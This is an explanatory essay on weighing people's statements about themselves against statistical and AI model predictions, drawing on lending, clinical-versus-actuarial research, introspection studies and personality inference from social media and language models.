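# When a model's prediction of a person contradicts what the person says: whose judgment counts

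## Background: two ways of knowing about a person

Lenders, hospitals, employers and software companies use statistical models to estimate things about people, such as whether they will repay a loan, how old they are or what they want. What people say about themselves sometimes differs from these estimates. Suppose a woman applies for a loan and tells the lender, "I will repay." The lender's model uses her file to estimate a 12% chance that she will default. Her statement is a *self-report*, which is anything a person says about their own history, state, traits, intentions or values. The 12% is a *behavioural prediction*, a model's estimate about a person, computed from records or behaviour and from the outcomes of other people with similar data.

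Whoever has to act on this case faces two questions. Which source is more likely to be right? And who is entitled to decide? It is easy to answer one of them with evidence that bears only on the other. (Whether "12%" and "I will repay" even contradict each other is a further matter, since most people with a 12% risk do repay.)

### Where each statement comes from

The borrower draws on memory, introspection and her own intentions. She remembers the month she paid late and why. She may know that she is about to start a better-paid job, or that she is thinking of leaving the one she has. *PERSONALITY DATA*, a chapter of the psychologist David Funder's textbook published by W. W. Norton, lists the advantages of self-reports. She is present in every setting of her life, while her friends see her in only one or two. Much of her inner life is visible only to her. Some self-reports are true by definition.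 For example, a person who thinks she has high self-esteem has it. Self-views also affect behavior, because what people attempt depends on what they think they can do. A borrower who is convinced that she will repay may cut her spending when money gets tight, so her confidence is partly a prediction of repayment and can also help cause it.

The same chapter sets out the weaknesses. Many people describe themselves as kinder or more honest than they are, some err in the other direction, and anyone can hold things back. Honest people also misjudge themselves, especially on traits they show so constantly that they no longer notice them. Another chapter, W. W. Norton's *ACCURATE SELF-KNOWLEDGE*, adds that people can misjudge themselves because traits are relative. Calling the borrower reliable means comparing her with other people, but she sees from the inside only what she decides to do, not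 what others would have done in her place. She can't conclude much from one late payment in three years unless she knows how often other borrowers pay late.

The model relies almost entirely on that comparison. In the simplest version, the lender finds past borrowers whose files match the applicant's on the recorded items (income, existing debt, late payments) and uses the share who defaulted as the estimate of her risk. If 12 of 100 matching borrowers defaulted, the estimate is 12%. Files rarely match exactly, so lenders fit an equation or a learning algorithm that pools information from similar borrowers, but the logic is the same. Her plans affect the estimate only to the extent that they have affected what is in her file.

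The computer scientist Benjamin Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives a short argument for why such shares are hard to beat. Suppose the lender must assign one number, p, to all 100 borrowers with the same file. It scores each forecast by the squared gap between p and what happened, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. Statisticians call this the Brier score, and lower is better. With 12 defaults the average score is

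0.12 × (1 − p)² + 0.88 × p²

This is smallest at p = 0.12, where it is about 0.106. Taking every borrower at her word means setting p to zero, which gives 0.12. In general, the best forecast for a group depends only on the group's rate of outcomes and the scoring rule. For example, if the lender instead counts right and wrong yes-or-no answers, the best answer for each of the 100 is "will repay", which is right 88 times, and the model's answer matches the borrower's.

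### What the numbers mean

An invented lender can illustrate the few statistical terms needed to understand these disputes. It has records of 1,000 past borrowers, 100 of whom defaulted.

The *criterion* is the outcome or measure used to check both the self-report and the prediction. Suppose this lender records a default when any payment becomes 90 days overdue within two years of the loan. Someone who falls 100 days behind but later repays in full has defaulted, while someone who falls 80 days behind and catches up has not. The borrower may well mean something different by "repay".

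The *base rate* is the share of the whole group that has the outcome, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Before anyone reads an applicant's file, 10% is the sensible estimate for each of them, so a figure of 12% puts our borrower only slightly above the average risk.

*Correlation*, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures rise and fall together across people. Suppose a model predicts that five borrowers will miss 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 payments, and they actually miss 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. Then r is 0.8. If they had missed 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 payments, r would have been 1, even though every prediction would have been two payments too low.

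The *AUC* ("area under the curve") is the chance that a model scores a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For example, if two defaulters have scores of 30% and 12%, and three people who repaid have scores of 20%, 8% and 5%, there are six possible pairs of one defaulter and one person who repaid. The defaulter has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUC measures only ranking, so halving all five scores would not change it.

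*Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome. If the lender flags the 200 borrowers with the highest scores and 60 of them default, the value is 30%. The other 140 repaid, and any of them who had said beforehand that they would repay would have been right. The value depends on the base rate as well as on the model, so the same model can have a high value where the outcome is common and a low one where it is rare.

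*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 borrowers with an estimate of 12%, about 12 should default. If 24 do, the model is badly calibrated, however well it ranks people. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores in heart surgery, describes pairs of models that rank patients almost equally well but differ sharply in calibration. A high AUC alone is therefore no reason to trust a particular figure such as 12%. Calibration is the relevant property when that figure is in dispute, but developers often don't report it. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which 63% of models came with a measure of how well they separate people with the outcome from people without it, and only 36% with a measure of calibration.

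All of these measures, including calibration, describe groups. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a 2024 guide to testing such models, points out that nobody can observe an individual's probability of an event, only whether the event happened. Whether or not our borrower defaults, the outcome won't show that 12% was the wrong number. The psychologist Gordon Allport went further in 1942, in a passage that Recht quotes. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80% chance of doing so. In his view, that delinquent is certain to reoffend or certain not to, and anyone who knew all the causes could tell which.

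The psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, answer objections of this sort with the example of a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette. The prisoner may choose between a revolver with one live round in six chambers and a revolver with five. He will play only once, but nobody would think the choice doesn't matter. That seems a good reply to anyone who holds that group figures are irrelevant to individuals. It doesn't settle the choice of *reference class*, which Grove and Meehl themselves call a real difficulty. The borrower belongs to many groups at once (people with her income, people in her trade, people who have just moved house), each with its own default rate, and the 12% reflects the lender's choice among them.

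### Formulas against experts

The best-known research on human judgment and statistical prediction goes back to Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Meehl asked whether an expert who thinks over the facts about a person predicts better than a formula that combines them mechanically. There was already some evidence from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois parolees by counting how many of 21 factors were in their favour, without weighting them. According to Recht, only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

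In a 1943 study, Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of new students' grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counsellors had both of these, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form that each student had filled out, and an interview. Grove and Meehl report that the counsellors did about as well as the equation for women and worse for men. They count about 20 such comparisons by 1954, and the statistical method did at least as well in every one.

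Later work strengthened this result. In 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl report that, of 136 studies, the formula was more accurate than the experts in 64, about equally accurate in 64, and less accurate in 8. Where the formula was more accurate, the margin was comparable to 60% correct against 50%. The 8 studies that favoured the experts had nothing obvious in common. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the 136 studies, and never had less.

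Recht accepts this record but thinks the way Meehl set up the comparison nearly guarantees it. Meehl considered only cases with a short list of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and judged both methods by their average success. Under those conditions, the group's rate is close to the best possible answer, for the reason shown in the Brier score example. Meehl knew that averages miss things. In his example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg, and anyone who has noticed the leg will predict better than the 90% rate does. Meehl proposed counting how often people who claim to have spotted such an exception turn out to be right. Recht also worries that formulas become less accurate as the population changes and that many institutions fail to update them.

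We can't tell from these studies whether to believe the borrower, because the human judges in them were judging other people. They were psychologists, psychiatrists, social workers, and members of parole boards and admissions committees. What a person said about herself was data for others to combine, and Grove and Meehl list "self-descriptions" among such data. Sarbin's students filled out forms and were interviewed, but the study compared the counsellors' predictions with the equation's and left out the grades the students themselves expected.

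The experts' extra information did not help them beat the models, so the borrower's having information the model lacks does not show that she predicts better. But unlike a prison psychiatrist predicting whether a parolee will reoffend, she partly decides the outcome, and she is usually the first to know about a broken leg. She also wants the loan, which gives her a motive to sound confident that outside judges don't have. Because these considerations favour different conclusions, settling the question takes studies that compare people's forecasts of their own behaviour with a model's forecasts of the same behaviour.

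### Being right and being entitled to decide

Meehl ended the 1954 book with the claim that "always the actuary will have the final word". Recht ends by rejecting that claim, but the two are partly talking about different things. Meehl's argument is about accuracy. He holds that a clinician who feels surer than usual about a case has to show that such feelings have a good record of being right. A lender could hold borrowers to the same standard. It could ask every applicant how sure they are of repaying, wait two years, and compare the answers with who repaid. If the answers helped predict repayment, the lender could add these self-reports to the formula to make its predictions more accurate, even though they had seemed to compete with the formula.

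That remedy helps with future applicants more than with a disagreement that exists today. Grove and Meehl imagine an equation that predicts Jones will succeed in dental school and a dean's committee that predicts, from the same facts, that he will fail. The school cannot both admit Jones and reject him, so someone has to choose which prediction to follow.

Recht's objection concerns that choice. Doctors and judges often weigh benefits that an average score leaves out, and the effect on the person herself matters more to her than the average effect. Showing that a model has a better Brier score does not answer this objection. If a model could forecast people's votes a month ahead more accurately than the voters themselves could, hardly anyone would conclude that it should fill in their ballots. People also normally give special standing to a person's sincere statements about her own mind,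 which philosophers call *first-person authority*, without first asking for her track record. But the person is not always the one entitled to decide. The lender may be within its rights to refuse the loan even if the borrower is the better judge of whether she will repay, and she may have a right to hear its reasons even if she is the worse judge.

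## Establish what each statement is about

The borrower in the loan example said "I will repay", and the lender's model put her risk of default at 12%. Suppose she had instead said "I intend to repay", and that all 100 borrowers with the same file say this and mean it. Twelve of them later default because they lose a job, fall ill or spend too much. All 100 told the truth, and the lender's figure was exactly right. The two don't conflict, because the borrowers were describing their intentions and the lender was predicting defaults.

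Even "I will repay" is compatible with a 12% risk of default, because most borrowers with that risk do repay. To contradict the model, the borrower would have to make a claim about the chance itself, such as "my chance of defaulting is at most 1%". False conflicts like these are worth ruling out first, because evidence about accuracy can't settle them.

### Six kinds of self-report

What a person can know about herself, and what others can check, depends on what she is talking about. Self-reports fall roughly into six kinds.

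| Kind of self-report | Example | What the person has to go on | What a model has to go on | Independent criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact on record | "I am 34" | Memory and her own papers | Linked records, or a guess from her face or behaviour | Yes: a birth certificate or payslip |
| Present state | "I am in pain" | The feeling itself | Face, voice, pulse, medical history | None that is fully independent of what she says |
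| Trait | "I am careful with money" | A lifetime of her own conduct, with little to compare it to | Traces of her conduct, compared with many other people's | Partial: tests, observed behaviour, ratings by people who know her |
| Cause of her own behaviour | "I paid late because I was ill" | Memory of the circumstances, plus a theory of what affects people | Patterns across many cases | Experiments on groups; rarely anything for one case |
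| Future conduct | "I will repay" | Her plans, private news and some control over the result | The rate among people with similar data | Yes, but only later |
| Intention or value | "I intend to repay", "Privacy matters to me more than price" | Her own deliberation and decisions | Her past choices | None that everyone accepts; her conduct is evidence |

The same statement can be about different things. Someone who says "I'm not depressed" may mean that her mood is fine today, that she isn't a gloomy person, or that no doctor has ever diagnosed her with depression. A model that flags her for depression may have learned to predict the diagnosis, so its prediction about her medical record could be correct even if she is right about her mood.

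Facts on record are the easiest to settle. If a website estimates from a video that a man is 16 and he says he is 34, the two claims conflict. He may be lying, but his passport can settle the question without anyone having to judge how well he knows himself. For the other kinds of statement, it matters how well people know themselves, and researchers have found that this varies a good deal.

### Present states

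In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2007) argues that people are often wrong about what they are feeling right now, even when they are calm and reflect carefully. Most people assume that nobody can correct them about this. In one of his examples, his wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He honestly tries to find the anger, doesn't find any, and says so. He writes, "My wife reads my face better than I introspect," and believes he is usually mistaken on these occasions.

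He also uses an example from vision. Most people he asks think they see a fairly wide area sharply at any moment, perhaps a square foot of desk. They can test this by looking straight ahead and slowly moving a playing card inward from the edge of their vision. They can't read the card until it is almost in the centre, because the eye picks up fine detail only across one or two degrees, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. Schwitzgebel grants that the card test measures what people can see, which may differ from what their experience is like. But most people who then practise attending to the areas they aren't looking at decide that they had misjudged their experience as well.

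Schwitzgebel argues that a person can be wrong about how things seem to her when "it seems" describes an experience. She can misdescribe her experience when she says "this line seems longer". In "it seems the Democrats will lose", the phrase instead expresses an opinion, and a sincere speaker can hardly be mistaken about holding it. At a 2002 seminar for philosophers of mind, 17 participants held that thinking has a feel of its own, beyond mental images and emotions, and 8 denied it. Both groups may have been right about themselves if their experiences differ, but Schwitzgebel finds it hard to believe that people with such similar bodies and behaviour could have such different experiences.

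A more moderate reply limits the scope of Schwitzgebel's conclusion. *Cognitive Phenomenology*, an essay on the experience of thinking, suggests that introspection is like other sources of knowledge, from which we learn the observable features of things but not necessarily their underlying nature. Much of Schwitzgebel's evidence concerns that underlying nature, in this case the structure of experience, which hospitals and employers have no reason to ask about. He concedes that it is hard to be badly wrong about a vivid pain or a bright colour directly in front of one, though he thinks people do confuse mild pains with itches and tingles.

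The anger is harder to set aside, because emotion-reading software is designed to estimate states like it. But it is difficult to say what would prove his wife right. A fast pulse can come from anger, fear or climbing stairs. Someone who knows him well can give him a good reason to reconsider, and he may change his mind. A measurement that could overrule him would be stronger, but none exists for most present states.

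### Traits

Statements about traits can be checked against more evidence. In *Who Knows What About a Person* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire tested when people know themselves better than others know them. In her self-other knowledge asymmetry model, the answer depends on how easily others can observe a trait and how much people care about scoring well on it. She expected people to be the better judges of their own traits when those traits are hard to see from outside, such as anxiety, and others to be the better judges of traits that everyone wants to have, such as intelligence.

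Vazire had 165 volunteers rate themselves, and four friends and up to four strangers rated each of them. Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) describes the tasks she used to check these ratings against something other than opinion. The volunteers took an IQ test, joined a group discussion with no appointed leader, and went through a stress test in which each gave a two-minute speech on camera, to stern-faced experimenters, about what they liked and disliked about their own body. The volunteers' own ratings were the most accurate for anxiety, while friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity. For extraversion, volunteers, friends and strangers were equally accurate.

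In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire explains that people have strong motives when they judge themselves, and that these distort their views in many directions. Vanity therefore doesn't explain the result on intelligence. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, she writes that some people overrated their intelligence and looks while others underrated them, and that the self-ratings were almost unrelated to the truth. Friends often rated the volunteers more highly than the volunteers rated themselves. Their ratings were too high, but they put people in roughly the right order, giving the highest ratings to the smartest and best-looking.

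The evidence does not show that friends are good judges of ability. *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity* (Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues, 2018) cites correlations of 0.22 to 0.27 for other people's estimates of someone's intelligence. It also cites a large synthesis in which people's estimates of their own abilities correlated with their performance at only 0.29 on average. Those self-estimates therefore account for about 8% (0.29 squared) of the differences in performance. The correlations ranged from 0.09 for nonverbal skills to 0.63 for verbal ability.

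They also ran their own test on 448 Austrian pupils aged about 14 or 18. Each pupil took tests of six abilities and estimated their own level right after each test, and two randomly chosen classmates estimated it as well. The researchers counted estimates as reasonably accurate if they correlated with the test scores at 0.2 or more, a low bar. Among the 14-year-olds, only classmates could judge verbal ability and only the pupils could judge how well they managed their emotions, much as Vazire's model would suggest. But pupils of both ages could judge their own creativity, whereas Vazire had found that friends were better judges of it. Neither the pupils nor their classmates could judge the 14-year-olds' spatial ability.

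The asymmetry also looks fairly weak outside the laboratory. In *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*, Beer and Vazire (2017) had 87 people carry a recorder for two days. They compared the participants' behavior with ratings from the participants themselves, acquaintances and strangers, and found modest effects. Vazire thinks that, on average, the people who know someone best know her about as well as she knows herself, and that each side knows some things the other doesn't.

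A model resembles an observer who has never met the person, because it has only outward traces of her behaviour. Vazire's results are therefore a reason to expect it to judge her sociability more accurately than her anxiety. But those results are about human judges, and a model may find signs of anxiety in data that no friend would notice.

### Causes of one's own behaviour

The best-known evidence against self-knowledge concerns people's explanations of what they have done. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason. When asked whether position could have played a part, virtually everyone denied it.

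Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly lead someone to make such a choice, rather than by remembering how they made it. The knit of a stocking is a plausible reason to choose it, but its place on a table isn't. If they are right, an outsider who knows only the basic facts of the situation should give much the same explanation as the person who made the choice.

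Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job applicant's file and rate her on four qualities. The researchers varied five details between readers, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. Afterwards the readers said how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect their own ratings. For intelligence, the readers' accounts correlated with the true effects at 0.94, and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders' were about the same. So having made the judgments themselves gave the readers no advantage over outsiders using common sense.

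Each of those correlations rests on only five points, one for each detail, and each point is an average over many readers. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so nobody can say how the spilled coffee affected a particular reader or whether her account of it was wrong. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be mistaken. They also acknowledge that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that in some of the experiments another reason may have mattered more than the one under study.

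Some philosophers object that sceptics who rely on the stockings experiment have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper object of introspection (*Telling Just What We Know*, 2025). On this view, a shopper could know that she compared the pairs and chose one without knowing that its position had influenced her. The distinction seems to me sound as a defence of introspection, but it doesn't help much in a dispute about why someone did something, because such a dispute is about the causes.

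Newer evidence is more favorable to people's explanations. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, gave each participant 100 choices between two homes to rent, which differed on nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. Participants then said how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting mathematical models to each person's choices. Reported and fitted weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in a study of films. On average, 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44 for homes.

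Morris and colleagues also compared participants with outsiders, as Nisbett and Bellows had, but got the opposite result. They showed each outsider all of one participant's choices and paid for accurate answers about the weights. The outsiders' average correlation was still lower than the participants' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Participants were less accurate about the method they had used to turn the weights into a choice, and only 35% to 47% got it fully right. Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the researchers' questionnaires or tests identified the accurate ones. People who felt they had insight into themselves were no more accurate than the rest.

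These findings are compatible with the results of the stocking study. Morris and colleagues listed the relevant attributes for their participants and told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The shoppers had no warning, and hardly anyone would suspect what influenced them. People seem able to say how much weight they gave to considerations they had in mind, but much less able to detect an influence they weren't considering. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes "choice blindness" experiments, in which people pick the more attractive of two faces and, on some trials, the experimenter then presents the other face as their choice. Many explain why they preferred it.

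A borrower who says she paid late because she was in hospital is probably right, since a hospital stay is hard to overlook and an obvious reason for a late payment. The lender's model may give weight to recent changes of address because people who move frequently default more, whether or not moving causes default. Its prediction is therefore not a competing explanation of why she paid late.

### Future conduct and intentions

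People who are mistaken about what influences their behavior can also be mistaken about what they will do. Nisbett and Wilson describe Bibb Latané and John Darley's finding that people are less likely to help someone in distress when there are other witnesses. When Latané and Darley described the experiments to new participants and asked what they would do, these participants said that the presence of others would make no difference to them. They may have been reluctant to admit that it would, but anyone who sincerely believes it makes no difference will overestimate how often she would help in a crowd.

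Nisbett and Wilson include plans, along with emotions, evaluations and facts about one's own past, among the things a person knows better than observers do. The borrower can therefore be the best authority on what she plans and still be overconfident about what she will do. When she says "I intend to repay," she may also be committing herself to repay as well as reporting her plan.

Statements about values are the hardest to check from outside. If someone says that privacy matters more to her than price and then buys the cheaper phone that tracks her, she may have misdescribed her values, been short of money that month, or not known about the tracking. The purchase is evidence about her values, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is true.

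### Ask one question with one time frame

Rewriting two statements as answers to the same question, over the same period, can show whether they conflict. For the loan, the question is how likely any payment is to become 90 days overdue within two years, which is how the lender defines default. The borrower may answer that she could be a month late around Christmas but would never let it get to 90 days. In that case, she had been using "repay" more strictly than the lender, and she is even more confident under the lender's definition. If she now puts the chance at 2%, her answer does conflict with the prediction of 12%.

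The two figures may also rest on different information. Suppose that 40 of the 100 borrowers whose files match hers have signed a contract for a better-paid job, and that 1 of those 40 defaults, compared with 11 of the other 60. The default rate is 12% for the whole group and 2.5% for those with the contract. Both figures are correct for their groups, and the lender can use the lower one if she shows the contract and the lender has enough past cases to know the rate. If she can add only that she feels sure, that feeling should count only if it has a good track record, as Meehl said of confident clinicians.

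Other conflicts disappear once the time frame is explicit. An employee tells her manager she is fine, while a wellbeing app rates her at high risk of burnout. If she means she feels fine this week, and the app estimates the chance of stress-related sick leave in the next six months, both can be right. The manager could ask her how she expects to be coping in six months, so that the two answers are at least about the same thing.

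Sometimes the two statements are about different things. The borrower may say she would rather keep her phone data private than get a cheaper loan, while a model predicts that she will tick the box to share it. Both can be right, for instance if she ticks the box because she needs the money or hasn't read the form. A lender that treats the predicted tick as proof that she wants to share her data is confusing what she will do with what she wants.

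## Check what the model was trained to match: personality inferred from digital traces

Suppose a woman says she is outgoing, but a model using only her Facebook activity scores her well below average for extraversion. Her description and the model's score concern the same trait over the same period, so they conflict. It helps to know what the developers trained the model to match before weighing one against the other.

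Models that infer personality from digital traces are usually trained to match questionnaire scores. Developers recruit thousands of volunteers who take a personality test and share their *digital traces*, the records people leave when they use devices and services, such as likes, posts, purchases and phone logs. Most of the tests cover the "Big Five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low). The developers then fit an equation that turns the traces into scores as close as possible to the volunteers' own.

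The model is therefore judged against self-reports. If a volunteer's answers give her 4.2 out of 5 for extraversion and the equation gives 2.9, the developers treat the difference of 1.3 as the equation's error, not hers. A perfect model of this kind would return exactly the score that each person's own answers produce, which anyone could get more easily by asking. Someone who dismisses the woman's answers because self-reports are unreliable also dismisses the evidence that the model works.

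In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) compare a chatbot's personality scores with a questionnaire's. They concede that such validation is "inherently circular", because nobody can observe true personality directly.

Researchers could test self-ratings and the model's scores against a measure that comes from neither the person nor the model. For example, they could record how many hours a week people spend with others and see which predicts those hours better. If the model's scores did, that would be a reason to prefer the scores to self-ratings, at least for questions about time spent with others.

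### Facebook Likes against friends and self-ratings

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) reports both kinds of test. The 86,220 volunteers had taken a 100-item personality questionnaire, and the model predicted their scores from their Facebook Likes, which users click to endorse a band, brand or film. The model used LASSO regression, which gives each Like a weight and sets the weights of uninformative Likes to zero. The researchers divided the volunteers into ten groups and predicted each group's scores with an equation fitted to the other nine, so no volunteer's own answers were used to fit the equation that predicted their scores.

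The model's scores correlated with the volunteers' self-ratings at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.49 for ratings by their Facebook friends. According to Stanford News (2015), the model needed 10 Likes to outperform a work colleague, 70 to outperform a friend or roommate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes.

These figures show whether the model or a friend better predicts how a person will rate herself. The researchers had fitted the model to self-ratings, while the friends gave their opinions of the volunteer, using a questionnaire of only 10 items. A friend who has noticed something that the volunteer hasn't, as Vazire's results suggest friends do with intelligence, gets a lower accuracy score for it.

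One of the paper's reviewers makes a related point in *Does a Computer Know Your Personality Better Than Your Friends?*, on the website of Hogan Assessments, which sells personality tests. A Like is itself a statement about a person's tastes, so the study partly links one self-report to another. The reviewer also converts the correlations to percentages. If someone rates herself above the median on a trait, the model will guess so 78% of the time and her friends 74.5%. Those figures match a shortcut, 50% plus half the correlation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the percentages are nearer 69% and 66%. Either way, the model leads by about three percentage points. The friends and the model also picked up different things, since each still correlated with the self-ratings (at 0.42 and 0.38) after the researchers controlled for the other.

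In a dispute between a person and a model, how well each one's ratings predict other outcomes matters more. Youyou and colleagues tested how well each set of trait scores predicted 13 outcomes and characteristics with known links to personality, including life satisfaction, depression, physical health and political attitudes. The model's scores predicted all of them except life satisfaction better than the friends' ratings did. They predicted four better than the volunteers' own ratings did: substance use, field of study, social network size and Facebook activity. The model's scores and the self-ratings were about level on political attitudes, and the self-ratings did better on most of the others.

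Most of the 13 outcomes were self-reports, which gave the self-ratings an advantage, as Youyou and colleagues point out. That makes the result on substance use more impressive. But two of the four outcomes on which the model beat the self-ratings were behaviour on Facebook, which it predicted from other behaviour on Facebook.

Likes can also help predict an outcome for reasons that have little to do with personality. Suppose that people who Like certain music festivals tend to score high on openness and also take more drugs. The model will give people with those Likes higher openness scores, and these scores may predict drug use better than a questionnaire does without measuring openness any better. Predicting drug use more accurately is a good reason to use the model's scores for that purpose, but a much weaker reason to trust its estimate of how open someone is.

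In a Cambridge thesis, *Assessment of individual differences in online social networks using machine learning*, Idani (2017) summarizes earlier research as showing that self-reports consistently predict outside outcomes better than machine ratings do. Idani then built a new system from the same kind of Facebook data and reports that it did about as well as questionnaires. Even by that result, the woman's answers and the model's score would start with equal weight.

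### What a correlation of 0.56 means for one person

It is convenient to measure extraversion in standard deviations from the average, so that about two thirds of people fall between −1 and +1. A forecaster who knows nothing about anyone guesses 0 every time, and has a typical error of 1. With a correlation of 0.56, the typical error is

√(1 − 0.56²) ≈ 0.83

Using the Likes therefore reduces the error by about a sixth. If the errors follow a bell curve, 90% of people will have questionnaire scores within about 1.4 standard deviations (1.645 × 0.83) of the prediction.

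Suppose the model puts the woman at −0.56, lower than its prediction for about five people in six. The 90% interval runs from −1.9 to +0.8, roughly the 3rd to the 79th percentile, so she could be one of the most introverted people in the sample or clearly more outgoing than most. The chance that her own answers would put her above average is about 25%. For someone with a prediction of −1.12, lower than the prediction for about 98% of people, that chance is still 9%.

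If a company tells 100 people with the same prediction as hers that they are "really" introverted, about 25 of them would score as more extraverted than average on the questionnaire that the developers trained the model to predict. If the woman has already taken that questionnaire and scored above average, she is one of the 25. Her actual score settles the matter, because the prediction was an estimate of that score.

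The prediction is more useful if she has only remarked in passing that she is outgoing. She may mean that she enjoys her friends' company, and may not have thought about how she compares with other people. A low prediction is then a fair reason to ask her the full set of questions.

The error of 0.83 is also an average over people. Idani found that people high in neuroticism were harder to predict from their Facebook data and people high in openness were easier, so the interval is too narrow for some users and too wide for others.

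### Phones and language models

Most later correlations are lower than 0.56, and so were some earlier ones. *Toward Psychoinformatics* cites a 2013 study of 58,000 Facebook users, also by Kosinski, in which Likes correlated with the five traits at 0.29 to 0.43. It also notes that smartphone call records give correlations of similar size. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* describes two meta-analyses of social media traces. In the one led by Azucar, the correlations ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. In Marengo and Montag's, they averaged about 0.3.

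Phone studies mostly keep self-report as the target. *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults*, published in June 2026, used up to a year of phone data on sleep, activity and phone use to predict young adults' daily reports of mood and stress. *mPulse Mobile Sensing Model for Passive Detection of Impulsive Behavior* used call logs, battery use and how often the screen went on and off to predict impulsivity. Its targets included self-reports and phone-based tasks that tested risk-taking and attention. Results on those tasks don't depend on whether people describe themselves as impulsive.

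Language models changed the method. A researcher can paste someone's posts into a prompt, define the five traits and ask for a rating, without training the model on anybody's questionnaire. A mismatch with self-report is then no longer an error by construction. But researchers still judge the ratings mainly by how well they match self-report, so most of the evidence that the ratings mean anything still comes from people's own answers. (The same is true when a language model, after a long interview, answers surveys in a person's place.)

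*Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (Peters and Matz, 2024) used ChatGPT to analyze 200 status updates from each of 1,000 Facebook users. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate 1,214 Italians from two years of posts, ten times each, and averaged the ratings. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews about people's recent emotional and social experiences.

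In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) reused the same interviews. They prompted one model in the usual way and *fine-tuned* another (trained it further) on the questionnaire scores of 80% of the participants, then tested it on the rest. Matšenas and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash hold 20 short chats with each participant. The table gives the range of correlations across the five traits.

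| Study | Material | Criterion | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz | Status updates, 1,000 people | 100-item questionnaire | 0.22 to 0.33 |
| Marengo and colleagues | Facebook posts, 1,214 people | 10-item questionnaire | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | Interviews, 518 people | 10-item questionnaire | At most 0.25 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026, prompted | The same interviews | 10-item questionnaire | −0.09 to 0.16 |
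| Zhu and colleagues, 2026, fine-tuned | The same interviews | 10-item questionnaire | −0.14 to 0.72 |
| Matšenas and colleagues | Guided chats, 33 people | 50-item questionnaire | 0.38 to 0.58 |

Marengo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.23 for extraversion. At that correlation, if a model ranked the woman as low as this one did, there would be a 41% chance that her own answers put her above average. Stronger models have come out since these studies and may do better.

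The model that researchers trained on questionnaire scores has the highest figure in the table. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* describes the same pattern in a large sample. The more the researchers customised a model, the better its scores matched self-report, and models that they only prompted did worst. This kind of training improves a model's ability to predict people's answers, so the model that matches self-report most closely is also the least independent of it.

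The Italian study suggests that consulting a second AI system does little to settle a disagreement between a model and a person. GPT-4o's and Gemini's ratings correlated with each other at 0.58 to 0.83, several times more closely than with what people said about themselves. Both models had read the same posts, so anything misleading in them could mislead both.

Running the same model again adds even less. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate the interviews three times, its ratings for "is outgoing, sociable" barely changed (0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the ratings from all three models in their main comparison correlated negatively with people's answers to that item. A model's stated confidence is no better guide. In a test described in a 360info article, ChatGPT often reported high confidence in estimates based on too little text.

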